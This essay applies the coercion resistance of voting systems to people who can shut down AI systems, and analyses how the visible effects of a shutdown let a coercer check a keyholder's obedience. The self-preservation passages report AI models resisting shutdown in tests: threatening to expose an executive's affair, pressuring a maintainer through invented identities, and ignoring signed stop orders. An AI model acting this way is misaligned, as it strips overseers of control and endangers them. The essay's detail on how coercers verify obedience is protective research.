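# How the Visible Effects of an AI Shutdown Undermine Coercion Resistance

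## Coercion resistance and the problem of visible outcomes

A voting system has coercion resistance when someone who threatens or pays a voter cannot tell afterwards whether the voter obeyed. A threat gives the voter no reason to obey if she expects the same treatment either way. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2002) formally defined the property.

People who control AI systems could use the same protection. Here, a correction is any authorized change to a running AI, from a small adjustment to a full shutdown, and a keyholder is anyone with authority to order one, alone or with others. Keyholders already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account.

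Suppose an engineer is the only keyholder for an AI system that the public can use. On Friday a man tells her to leave it running over the weekend, or he will hurt her brother. On Saturday morning she orders a shutdown anyway, over a channel that nobody can tap and that keeps no record. A few minutes later, the man sees the AI stop answering in his browser window.

Her message stayed secret, but this did not help her, because the man who had threatened her could see the outcome he had made the threat about without reading the message.

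### Secrecy, receipts and coercion

Ballot secrecy, which cryptographers usually call privacy, protects a voter from an onlooker. Juels and colleagues define it against an adversary who never interacts with voters. An election is private if he cannot guess anyone's vote better than he could from the published totals alone. This definition is too weak against someone who gives voters instructions. In many electronic schemes, each voter signs an encrypted ballot and posts it on a public board. A mix network, a group of servers that shuffles the ballots before anyone reads them, then breaks the link between voter and vote. But a coercer can encrypt a vote himself, hand it to the voter, and check the board to see that she posted it.

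Receipt-freeness means that a voter cannot prove how she voted, even if she wants to. A vote buyer knows she has no proof to show him, so she can take his money and vote as she likes. Juels and colleagues pointed out that receipt-freeness does not protect a voter who is ordered not to vote. Nearly all the receipt-free schemes of the time openly identified voters as they voted, so a coercer who demanded abstention could check who had taken part. He could also demand the voter's secret key and vote in her place.

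Coercion resistance covers these attacks too. It requires a counter-strategy, a way for the voter to appear to obey the coercer while doing what she wants. In the scheme that Juels and colleagues propose, she gives the coercer a fake key that he cannot tell from a real one, and votes with the real key at another time. The talliers discard any vote he casts with the fake key. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2006), in *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting*, found that coercion resistance implies receipt-freeness, which implies ballot secrecy.

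The formal definition of coercion resistance is a guessing game. A coin flip decides whether the voter submits to the coercer or runs her counter-strategy. The coercer looks at everything he has access to and guesses which she did. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) uses a version by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt with two conditions. The voter must achieve her own goal with overwhelming probability, and the coercer's ability to tell the two cases apart must stay below some bound, δ.

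That bound limits the coercer's advantage, which is the probability that he concludes "obeyed" when the person obeyed minus the probability that he concludes it when she did not. If the advantage is 0, he learns nothing about whether she obeyed. Suppose he concludes "obeyed" in 90 of 100 cases of obedience and 85 of 100 cases of disobedience, an advantage of 0.05. If he punishes whenever he concludes that she disobeyed, she has a 10% risk of punishment if she obeys and a 15% risk if she disobeys, so disobeying adds only five percentage points. If the advantage were 1, he would always know whether she obeyed, and would punish her if and only if she disobeyed.

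The engineer is close to that extreme. If her AI goes down by itself on 2% of weekends, the man sees it run all weekend 98% of the time when she obeys and never when she shuts it down, so his advantage is 0.98.

For the engineer, the two conditions in the definition conflict. A voter wants to add one vote to a total, which usually hides it. The engineer wants the AI to stop, and the man coercing her is watching whether it stops, so if she succeeds, he has evidence of what she did. The closest case in the voting literature is a voter whose ballot counts for more than other people's, since a sole keyholder in effect holds all the votes. Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech (2012), in *Privacy for Weighted Votes and Multi-Voter Coercion*, observed that a common test of vote privacy was not designed for weighted votes. In that test, two voters swap votes and an outsider should notice no difference,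 but if a large shareholder and a small one swap, the result itself may change.

### The channel and the effect

Information about a keyholder's decision can leak through the channel that carries the order, which includes the message, the login, the signature and any log entry. It can also leak through the order's effect on the AI.

Elections have had both kinds of leak. Loki, a voting protocol from 2024, publishes a record of ballots for each voter, and a server adds dummy ballots so that outsiders cannot tell which ones the voter cast. Qiao and colleagues found that the pattern of dummy ballots still let a coercer detect whether a voter had obeyed an order not to vote. They could repair this channel leak by returning to secret credentials that the voter and the authorities agree on in advance.

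An effect leak is harder to repair. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) gives an example in which a coercer tells a voter to choose candidate A, but she and everybody else vote for other candidates. The published result has no votes for A, so the coercer is certain that she disobeyed. Better encryption would not have helped her, because the leak is in the result itself, which an election has to announce.

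Juels and colleagues set this problem aside. They compare a real voting system with an ideal one in which the coercer learns only the final tally, and they count the real system as coercion resistant if it gives him no significant advantage beyond that. This is sensible for elections. Applied unchanged to an off switch, though, the definition would make the ideal switch one where the coercer learns only whether the AI stopped. The engineer's switch meets that standard, but her brother is no safer for it. An analysis of AI shutdown should therefore consider the coercer's whole advantage, including the part that comes from the outcome.

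Some designers of AI controls want the channel to reveal who decided. They have a good reason, since someone who restarts a malfunctioning AI should probably have to answer for it. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a scheme for deciding whether a halted AI agent may resume. A human signs the decision together with the system's evidence about the halt, and Fernandez proves that no signer can later deny having made it. But the signed record is also a receipt that a coercer can demand as proof of how the person decided. In Fernandez's tests, a rule requiring two signatures blocked all 2,000 attempts to push a decision through with one captured key. The rule protects the AI from a single coerced person, but it doesn't protect that person, because a coercer can still check whether they signed.

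Authentication also affects how much a visible shutdown reveals about who ordered it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted stop requests in files that AI agents read while working, and the agents could not check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. If an agent will stop for anyone, a stop is weak evidence against its keyholder, but if it stops only for a verified keyholder, there are few suspects. Unreliable shutdown can also hide whether the keyholder gave an order. On one benchmark, the models ignored or refused 3.6% of stop requests even when they could check signatures. If the engineer's orders failed that often, and the AI never went down for other reasons, the man's advantage would fall from 1 to about 0.96. But she would escape detection only when her order failed to stop the AI, so making shutdown unreliable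 is not a good way to protect her.

We assume from here on that the channel is perfect, meaning that no one can intercept the order, the keyholder has no proof of it to hand over, and no log contains her name. The effect of the order would still be visible.

### Forced inaction and forced action

"Do not correct it" and "change it as I say" are different demands, and a coercer checks them in different ways.

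Forced inaction corresponds to forced abstention in elections, and it is the natural demand for someone who wants a dangerous or profitable AI to keep running. The coercer is looking for any intervention, and he can detect one without understanding it if he notices that the AI has stopped or now refuses something it did last week. But he can't easily tell whether the keyholder he threatened caused the change, because AI systems also go down and change for unrelated reasons. If he punishes her for every change, he will sometimes punish her when she has obeyed, which weakens his threat. He also has to keep watching, because a keyholder who has obeyed so far can still intervene later.

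Under forced action, the coercer has the advantage of choosing which particular change to look for. Juels and colleagues left write-in votes out of their model because of the same problem. A voter may write in any name, so a coercer can dictate a random string of letters as the "candidate" and then look for it in the published tally. A similar trick would presumably work on an AI. Along with the change he really wants, the coercer could demand that the model answer an odd question in an odd way, and then ask it that question. He doesn't need the trick if he demands a shutdown, because the shutdown itself is visible.

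The keyholder's possible excuses depend on what she was ordered to do. If she was ordered to do nothing but acts anyway, the AI must stop or change often enough for other reasons that one more instance is little evidence that she disobeyed. If she was ordered to act but doesn't, she needs a believable reason why nothing happened, such as a failed update or a colleague who refused to approve it, or an imitation of the change good enough to fool the person checking.

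### Who the coercer might be

An ordinary criminal sees what any customer sees, plus whatever is on the keyholder's screen if he is in the room. In *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody, and where duress features land against it*, a forum post about criminals who physically threaten cryptocurrency owners, user1 (2026) points out that a person can prove she knows a key by signing something with it, but cannot prove that she has no other copy. The same is true of keyholders here, so a criminal who takes the engineer's laptop cannot be sure that he has the only copy, and he has to watch the AI if he cares about the outcome.

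A faction inside the organization sees far more, including internal dashboards, error reports and who came in on Saturday. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists AI systems with a singular loyalty to an institution's leaders among the risk factors for a seizure of power, and leaders attempting one would have strong reason to pressure anyone who could switch the systems off. A state may be able to watch network traffic or compel a company to open its records. It can also wait and collect many observations, which matters when each one is only weak evidence. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) names foreign governments and cybercriminals among the likely attackers of the people who oversee AI.

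Suppose either of two keyholders can stop an AI, and it stops. An outsider has two suspects, but each keyholder has only one because she knows her own decision.

The AI itself may be the coercer. *The Law of Stop* (2026) distinguishes AI from ordinary machines by a system's capacity to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Such a system is still running after a small correction and might notice that it has changed, but it observes nothing after a complete shutdown. A threat from an AI would therefore need something that outlasts it: an accomplice, another copy, or a message that goes out unless the AI keeps cancelling it.

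The evidence that models behave this way comes mostly from tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which several models threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair unless he stopped their shutdown. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that an agent in a 2026 test used invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* notes that the test's design had encouraged such behaviour. Biyani and colleagues found that refusals to stop were rare overall, but some agents confirmed the operator's signature and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that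 this tells us much about catastrophic ones, because the most thorough study used a single harmless task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions removed it in a follow-up on three models. He seems right about catastrophe, but the tests still show that a model facing shutdown can produce a threat when it has a secret it can use.

### Existing work on threatened overseers

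No published protocol appears to apply coercion resistance to the shutdown or correction of an AI. The argument about AI relies on analogies to elections and other fields where people have had to hide the cause of a visible event, so it could fail wherever AI differs from those fields.

The most closely related work is by Ditz and colleagues, who list bribery and coercion among attacks on human overseers. Against coercion, they recommend training, procedures for escalating a threat, and secure channels for whistleblowers. These measures are sensible for an engineer who dares to report a threat, but they don't stop the coercer from checking in a browser whether the engineer obeyed. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied threats against overseers that were themselves AI agents. Prompting an agent to coerce its overseer raised approval of its flawed proposals by about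 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for deception, so threats may not be an AI's most effective tactic. The threatening agent learned of each decision directly, and the study did not test what would happen if it could not.

The online forum proposal *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* would run an AI entirely on encrypted data and split the key among secret custodians, who could cut the AI off from the world by destroying enough of their pieces. One commenter objected that the AI might threaten the custodians. The proposal's author replied that it would first have to find out who they were, and added that using a physical switch reveals who holds it. Anonymity may well be worth having, but it protects a custodian only until someone learns her name, and the engineer's coercer already knew who she was.

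## Elections: how a published total hides one vote, and when it does not

An election protects a voter from coercion by mixing her choice into a total with everyone else's. The kill-switch proposal would hide its custodians' identities, but an election cannot hide hers because her name is on a public roll. How well the total protects her depends on how many other people vote, how well the coercer can predict their votes, and what he tells her to do.

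### Handing over a fake credential

The scheme of Juels and colleagues begins when a registrar gives each eligible voter a credential, a long random string. The registrar delivers it by post or in person so that the coercer cannot intercept it, then publishes an encrypted copy beside the voter's name on the roll. Only the talliers can decrypt this copy, and a majority of them must cooperate to do so because each holds only a share of the key.

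To vote, the voter encrypts her choice of candidate and her credential and posts both to a public board through an anonymous channel, without signing anything or logging in. She attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that her encrypted choice is one of the listed candidates and reveals nothing else. Without the proof, a coercer could make her vote for a meaningless name and use it as a receipt.

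Suppose a coercer demands a voter's credential. She makes up another random string and gives him that. He can't check it against the roll because every credential there is encrypted. The board accepts ballots with any credential, so he can cast one and watch it appear. When she is alone, she votes with her real credential.

After voting closes, the talliers do the following:

1. They throw out ballots whose proofs fail.
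2. They compare the encrypted credentials with each other, using a test that shows whether two encrypted messages match but not what they contain. If several ballots carry the same credential, they keep one.
3. They shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining ballots with a mix network.
4. They shuffle the encrypted credentials from the roll in the same way, test each ballot against this list, and drop every ballot without a match.
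5. They decrypt the choices on the ballots that are left and count them.

The talliers drop the coercer's ballot in step 4. They shuffle the ballots first, so he can see that some were dropped but not whether his was among them.

All this fails if the registrar leaks credentials, if the coercer controls most of the talliers, or if he never leaves the voter alone. The voter also has to lie convincingly. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) raises the questions of whether voters can tell their real credential from a fake one, and whether they can create a fake while being threatened. If voters can't tell the two apart, a corrupt registrar could keep the real credentials and give voters only fakes, so their votes would never count.

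The scheme is also slow, because step 2 compares every ballot with every other. A million ballots would need about 500 billion comparisons. Athena, a later system that *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes, keeps the fake credentials, but its computation grows only in proportion to the number of ballots.

### How much a perfect election leaks

Even if this scheme works perfectly, the coercer can still see the published result. Juels and colleagues give the example of a coercer who orders one voter to stay at home and knows that all 100 other voters will vote. If the total is 101, he knows she disobeyed. The total can hide her vote only if he is unsure how many of the others will vote. If each of them votes with a probability of 70%, his advantage in detecting her disobedience from turnout alone drops from 1 to about 0.09.

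*Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2011) measures this leak with the two-condition definition of coercion resistance. The voter must reach her own goal, and the coercer's advantage must be at most δ. The paper models obedience as a dummy strategy, in which the voter passes every message between the coercer and the voting system, so he in effect casts her vote. In the paper's example, where δ is 0.8, obeying can raise her chance of collecting a $100 bribe by 80 percentage points.

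In *Surveying definitions of coercion resistance*, Haines and Smyth (2019) examined other formal definitions from four papers and found all but one unsuitable. The remaining one was hard to apply because it required laborious combinatorics. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability*, the original definition by Juels and colleagues seems to need a patch before any system can satisfy it.

In an ideal election, a trusted authority collects the votes and publishes only the number for each candidate. δ is still above zero, because there is always some chance that the result gives the voter away, as it does when the coercer's candidate gets no votes. Küsters and colleagues give a formula for the lowest δ that such an election can reach:

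δ = max over j of Σ [P(r | j) − P(r | i)], summed over the results r for which P(r | j) ≥ P(r | i)

The voter wants candidate i, and the coercer demands that she vote for j. P(r | j) is the probability of result r if she votes for j, where r is the result after the coercer subtracts any votes he controls. The formula describes the best possible guesser, who guesses that she obeyed or disobeyed according to which makes the result more likely. It takes a maximum because the coercer can choose the demand that lets him learn the most.

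Suppose a voter wants candidate A, but a coercer demands that she vote for B. Ten other people vote honestly, each equally likely to choose A or B, and nobody abstains. The coercer's best rule is to conclude that she obeyed if B gets at least six of the eleven votes. If she obeys, B needs at least five of the other ten votes, which happens with probability 62.3%. If she votes for A, B needs at least six, and the probability falls to 37.7%. The difference of 24.6 percentage points equals the probability that the other ten split five to five.

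The same cancellation happens for any number of voters, so in this two-candidate case δ equals the largest single probability in the binomial distribution of the other votes. By this calculation, δ is about 0.25 with 10 other honest voters, 0.08 with 100 and 0.025 with 1,000. It varies inversely with the square root of the number of voters, so halving it takes four times as many.

A total hides one vote less well when support is lopsided. If only 1% of the others favor B, a voter among 100 others faces a δ of about 0.37 instead of 0.08. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) points out that a voter who fears the coercer's candidate might get no other votes may feel that she has to obey, even if she is wrong about the odds and the system satisfies the standard definitions.

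Only voters whose choices the coercer doesn't know protect a coerced voter. Küsters and colleagues imagine an ideal election after which half of the voters, chosen by coin flips, publish how they voted. This gives voters very poor privacy, but a coerced voter can lie about her vote and hide among the half who didn't publish. With 1,000 other voters and equal support, her δ would rise from 0.025 to only about 0.036.

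Küsters and colleagues found the opposite problem in ThreeBallot, a paper voting scheme. With two candidates, each voter fills in three slips, marking her own candidate on two and the other candidate on one, and takes home a copy of one slip. In their variant, every ordinary voter leaves one slip blank, and an onlooker learns nothing beyond the totals. But a coercer can order a voter to bring home a slip marked only for B. If she secretly votes for A, she has to mark A on both of the other slips. The published pile then has one blank slip too few, which exposes her because every other voter left exactly one blank.

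### Discarded ballots and dummy ballots

The scheme of Juels and colleagues shows the coercer how many ballots had bad credentials, which an ideal election would not. If a voter hands him a credential and he casts a single ballot with it, the talliers discard one more ballot if she lied. If nobody else casts a ballot with a bad credential, he knows for certain whether she lied.

Juels and colleagues saw this and suggested that voters, officials or outsiders post some invalid ballots as noise. The amount needed can be calculated as before, because the coercer is again trying to tell a random number from that number plus one. If other people's invalid ballots average five and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the count of invalid ballots gives him an advantage of about 0.18. With an average of 100, the advantage is about 0.04.

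Repeat voting also leaks information, because the talliers look for duplicates before they shuffle, so anyone can see which posted ballots share a credential. Qiao and colleagues report that Cortier and colleagues found a statistical attack on the scheme that exploits information leaked by repeat voting. Their fix takes more computation than the original scheme.

Loki, the 2024 protocol with dummy ballots, depends heavily on repeat voting. Its server adds at least one dummy to every voter's record, which makes the attack by Qiao and colleagues possible. If a coercer orders a voter to abstain and her record contains only one ballot at the end (not counting the second copy the server makes of each ballot), that ballot must be a dummy, so she must have obeyed.

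Loki's designers wanted the server to vote about as often as real people do, so that its ballots would blend in. In Qiao and colleagues' model of Estonia's 2021 local election, 95.47% of voters voted once. A server that copied them would nearly always add one dummy ballot. An obedient voter would then have one ballot in her record about 95% of the time, while a disobedient one would have at least two. Calculated roughly, this gives the coercer an advantage of 0.95.

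The dummies should have been designed to hide one additional ballot, not to imitate typical behavior. Their number should therefore vary widely. If the server picked any number from 1 to 20 with equal probability, the coercer's advantage from the length of the record would fall to 0.05, and the server would add about ten dummies per voter on average.

Loki has another flaw that more dummies would not fix. A voter shows the server that a ballot is genuine by including an encrypted list of the places in her record where she voted freely, and she gives a coercer a false list. Since most people vote only once, there are few plausible lists, and he can try them all. Qiao and colleagues calculated that if people vote as they do in Estonia and the coercer has time to cast three ballots, he succeeds at least 80.53% of the time. The server then treats his ballot as hers, and she no longer knows the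 list she would need to correct it. Qiao and colleagues also proved that no protocol in a broad class can stop last-minute coercion unless voters and officials share a secret in advance.

### Small counts

The calculations for an ideal election assumed one large total, but officials usually publish results for much smaller groups. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2025) measured what this revealed in Maricopa County, Arizona, in the 2020 general election. In most US states, the public can look up who voted, in which precinct, and whether they voted in person or by mail. If everyone in such a group chose the same candidate, the published result reveals how each of them voted.

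The risk that a published total reveals someone's vote falls quickly as groups grow. Kuriwaki and colleagues show that a group of N voters has, on average, N × Σ wᴺ voters whose choice is revealed, where w is each candidate's share of support, summed over all candidates. In a race split 70% to 30%, the expected number is 1.1 for a group of three and below 0.01 for a group of 22.

Maricopa County reports totals by precinct and method of voting, which revealed at least one choice for 1,088 of 2,089,563 voters (0.05%). Releasing every anonymous ballot would have raised that number to 3,492 (0.17%), while reporting totals by precinct alone would have lowered it to 19.

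Most of the 3,492 ballots with a revealed vote belonged to tiny categories. Provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility is in doubt on election day, were 0.3% of all ballots but 47% of those with a revealed vote. Some states therefore withhold details for small groups. In Maricopa County, merging or hiding groups of five or fewer would have prevented 65% of the revelations. Preventing all of them would have required a threshold of 31, which would also have obscured the ballots of more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk.

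Someone who voted in a precinct can learn more from its published total than an outsider can, because they know their own vote. If 19 of 20 mail voters chose Trump, the one Biden voter knows how all the others voted, just as one of two keyholders can work out what the other did.

These numbers are reassuring about accidental exposure but less informative about coercion. Kuriwaki and colleagues mainly counted votes that a reader could deduce with certainty, and a coercer can act on much weaker evidence. A voter among 30 others in an evenly split precinct is safe by their measure unless the vote is unanimous, yet the coercer still has an advantage of about 0.14. They also left out people who reveal their own votes, which a coercer can order a voter to do.

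### Ballots that work as signatures

In Australian elections, voters rank the candidates. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains how a coercer can use these rankings to check how someone voted. He tells the voter to put his candidate first and then rank the unpopular candidates in an order he dictates. He then looks for a ballot with that order, perhaps as an official observer of the count. With ten candidates, there are 362,880 ways to rank the other nine, so he can give every voter he threatens a different order.

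Researchers call this a signature attack or an Italian attack. The second name comes from a practice once common in Sicily, according to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017). The coercer's advantage can be close to 1 in an electorate of any size, because nobody else is likely to rank the minor candidates in the order the coercer chose. A ballot with many separate contests allows the same attack. Twenty minor yes-or-no questions allow more than a million patterns, so releasing whole ballots could greatly increase a coerced voter's exposure, even though it made little difference to accidental exposure in Maricopa County.

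Officials can defeat the attack by splitting each ballot into separate questions before publishing it. This doesn't work for ranked ballots, because counting them requires the whole ranking. *vVote* (2014), which describes an electronic system for the Australian state of Victoria, leaves the attack unaddressed because the system would run alongside paper ballots with the same weakness. In *STAR-Vote* (2012), auditors can check the totals without the full set of ballots being published.

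*Risk-Limiting Tallies* proposes revealing only a random sample of the ballots, each equally likely to be chosen. If a coercer dictates a pattern for a voter's ballot and it doesn't appear, she can say that the sample missed it. Suppose officials reveal a tenth of the ballots and nobody else uses her pattern. The coercer then finds it 10% of the time when she obeys and never when she disobeys. His advantage, the difference between those two probabilities, is 0.1, down from 1 when every ballot is revealed. A close race needs a larger sample to establish who won, which gives her less protection.

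### Publishing only the winner

Tally-hiding goes further and publishes only the winner. The talliers add up the votes in encrypted form, compare the encrypted totals, and decrypt only the name of the candidate who came first. The Italian attack then fails because the talliers publish no ballots. A coercer also can't see that his candidate got no votes.

The coercer still learns something if the voter's ballot decides the election. With two candidates and an even number of other voters, that happens only when the others tie, so his advantage is exactly the probability of that tie. The table compares this with his advantage when officials publish the full totals, both for an evenly split race and for one in which each of the other voters has a 60% chance of preferring the leader. All figures are calculated from the formula for an ideal election.

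| Other honest voters | Even race, full totals | Even race, winner only | 60–40 race, full totals | 60–40 race, winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.026 | less than 0.000001 |

In the even race, hiding the totals doesn't help, because the coercer's best rule was already to look only at who won. In the 60–40 race with 1,000 others, hiding them removes almost all of the leak, but only because her vote is very unlikely to change the outcome.

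Kuriwaki and colleagues encounter the same limit with differential privacy, a standard under which no single person's data may noticeably change the probability of any published answer. Applying it to the question of who won would require choosing winners so that one vote could never matter. North Carolina adds random numbers to some of its detailed results and warns that the candidate who leads in them may not be the certified winner. When a few keyholders vote on shutting down an AI, outsiders likewise see only the outcome, but each vote has a good chance of deciding it.

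Hiding totals also makes it harder to catch a false result. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, where the electoral board announced that the incumbent had won with 52% and withheld the polling-station figures, which showed that he had lost. A tally-hiding scheme would need a published proof that the declared winner won, and the public would have to trust mathematics that few people can check.

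### Punishing or rewarding a whole polling station

A coercer who cannot tell which voter disobeyed him can punish everyone who might have. He can announce that a village will lose its road or its cash payments if his candidate gets too few votes there, and he needs only the village's total to carry out the threat.

Rueda (2017), in *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation*, studied the milder version, in which brokers buy votes and base future payments on published results. He combined reports of manipulation from election monitors and citizens in Colombia with survey data, and found more vote buying in places with smaller polling stations.

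Small stations could be common in places where vote buying thrives for other reasons, such as poverty. To address this, Rueda used the limit on the number of voters per station. Rueda and Ruiz (2020), in *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption*, explain that most Colombian stations are capped at 400 registered voters and that the country publishes results for each station. A precinct that has 401 voters instead of 400 needs two stations instead of one, so its average station size drops to about 200, though little else about the precinct differs. Comparing municipalities around these thresholds separates the effect of station size from most other differences.

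Rueda concluded that smaller stations lead to more vote buying because brokers check group totals rather than identify individuals. *30.3 Inference*, a re-analysis of his data, puts the effect of station size between −1.25 and −0.72, and every value in that range means less vote buying in larger stations. Rueda and Ruiz used the same cap to study what happens after the election, and found that a 10% increase in reports of vote buying raised the probability that authorities would prosecute the mayor for misconduct by 4.8 percentage points.

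The fewer voters a published total covers, the more easily a broker can tell whether the people he paid kept the bargain. Suppose he pays 100 people, each of whom would otherwise have had a one-half chance of backing his candidate. If they all keep the bargain, the candidate gains about 50 votes. In an evenly split station of 400 voters, chance typically moves the total by about 10 votes, so the broker can easily detect the gain. If he could see only a total for 40,000 voters, chance would move it by about 100 votes, and the gain would be hard to detect.

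Each person still has little influence on whether the group loses its payment. If the other 99 obey, one person's defection raises the chance of losing it by at most about five percentage points. Each voter is as well protected as the formula implies, but the group has almost no protection, since the broker's advantage for all 100 together is about 0.99. Neighbors who all stand to lose presumably put pressure on each other, so the broker would not need to find out who defected. Rueda's evidence concerns payments, not violence, but a threat against a village would rely on the same arithmetic.

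Publishing results only for larger areas would weaken this kind of control. Germany already merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another. But totals for small areas also help expose fraud by officials. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite a field experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, in which researchers told polling station managers that someone would photograph their initial counts and publish them. Those managers' stations showed substantially less manipulation.

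## Off switches with several keyholders

Several current proposals for AI off switches would have a small group vote on whether to shut down the AI, mainly so that a thief with one key or an official with bad motives could not act alone. None appears to include a way for a member to safely defy someone who threatens her. How well the group hides her vote depends on how many members must agree and how the others are likely to vote.

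### Chips that need a license to keep running

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Every block does a simple job that the chip cannot work without, such as directing data to the right place, and stops doing it when its permission runs out:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero.
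2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

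The chip is designed to stop when its license expires because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A coercer who wants the AI to keep running therefore has to make a keyholder sign the next license, not just do nothing. He then has to watch whether the AI keeps running after the old license expires.

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each license together, as a defense against stolen keys. Petrie leaves open who would sign, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that belong to an international agreement. Petrie does not discuss threats against the signers, though their effect depends heavily on how many signatures are required. If all five keyholders must sign each license, a single refusal stops the chips. If any three of the five can renew it, stopping the chips takes three refusals. In general, if m of n keyholders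 must sign, it takes n − m + 1 refusals to cause a shutdown, so requiring more signatures reduces the number of refusals needed.

Outsiders would see the AI stop when its last license ran out. Petrie suggests licenses should last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop the chips at once. A long enough break would look the same as a refusal, so a keyholder who refused could blame the connection. But Petrie also recommends backups such as satellite links, and each one makes that excuse harder to believe.

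### Rules that a quorum can update

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let authorized parties change what a chip may do after its owner has installed it. A separate processor would check the chip's work against the current rules, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an update process in which this processor accepts new rules once it counts valid signatures from k of n authorized parties. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a small adjustment might need only a simple majority. An update could also change who the signers are.

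In Petrie and Aarne's sample code, every signature includes the signer's identity, so anyone who obtains an update can see who approved it. They add that it may be useful to prove which updates a party did and did not sign. Such proof would help hold governments to their promises, but it would also be a receipt, like the signed decisions in Fernandez's scheme. Threshold signatures are a partial remedy, because several people produce one signature together and it can look the same whoever took part. They would keep the names out of the update, but people could still see that the chips had stopped.

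*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which a few major states or blocs must all approve each change to the rules governing chips. The rules expire after a set time, such as three months, and chips without valid rules lock down. One state could therefore stop everybody's chips by withholding its approval. Aarne and Petrie worry that it would use this power to extract concessions, especially if it had secretly freed its own chips from the rules. They suggest letting a majority of the approvers, or even just one, extend the old rules. For licenses that governments could withhold at will, they suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states, so that nobody's chips would be disabled unless all of those states refused to sign.

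Aarne and Petrie are therefore concerned with coercion by keyholders. They note, for instance, that if two of three blocs must approve an extension, those two can make demands of the third. They don't discuss what happens when someone threatens the official who signs for a bloc.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on what such hardware must do, the researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple says signers should be able to update the rules about every ten minutes so they can respond to an emergency. He also wants owners to be able to trust that the hardware will limit their computing only under disclosed policies, and that the governing body has no "secret lever" for shutting down their AI.

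Owners have good reason to want this, because a hidden off switch could be used against them. But the criterion rules out protecting a keyholder by passing off a deliberate shutdown as a hardware fault. It still seems to allow a secret vote. The governing body could disclose that three approvals out of five stop the chips, and that this is why they have now stopped, without disclosing who approved. A coercer would then know that the shutdown was deliberate, and only the other four votes would conceal how the keyholder voted.

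### Halts that governments order

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need to jointly halt dangerous AI work. They judge that governments could already restrict computing at the data center level, for example with kill switches for the chips, but that controls inside the chips themselves still lack working prototypes. They think shutting down an AI that runs only in data centers would be fairly simple. If it had spread to personal computers, governments might have to cut parts of the power grid, and even that might fail.

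Governments make the decision in this scheme, and they want outsiders to see the result. Barnett and colleagues suggest that rival states could confirm that a chip factory has closed by checking satellite images and electricity use. They don't discuss threats against the officials who decide, but one of the plans they assess, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies mainly on threats. States would threaten sabotage to deter each other from building destabilizing AI. Such a threat works only if the state making it can see whether the other side obeyed, so hiding obedience would undermine the plan.

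The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

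The bill would make an order public. The company must tell its users about the order as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance and report to Congress on the reasons for the order. A coercer trying to stop the Secretary from issuing an order would only have to watch for such a notice to know whether the threat had failed. The bill has no provision for threats against the Secretary. It does count interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident, which might cover someone who threatens a company's engineer after the order is issued.

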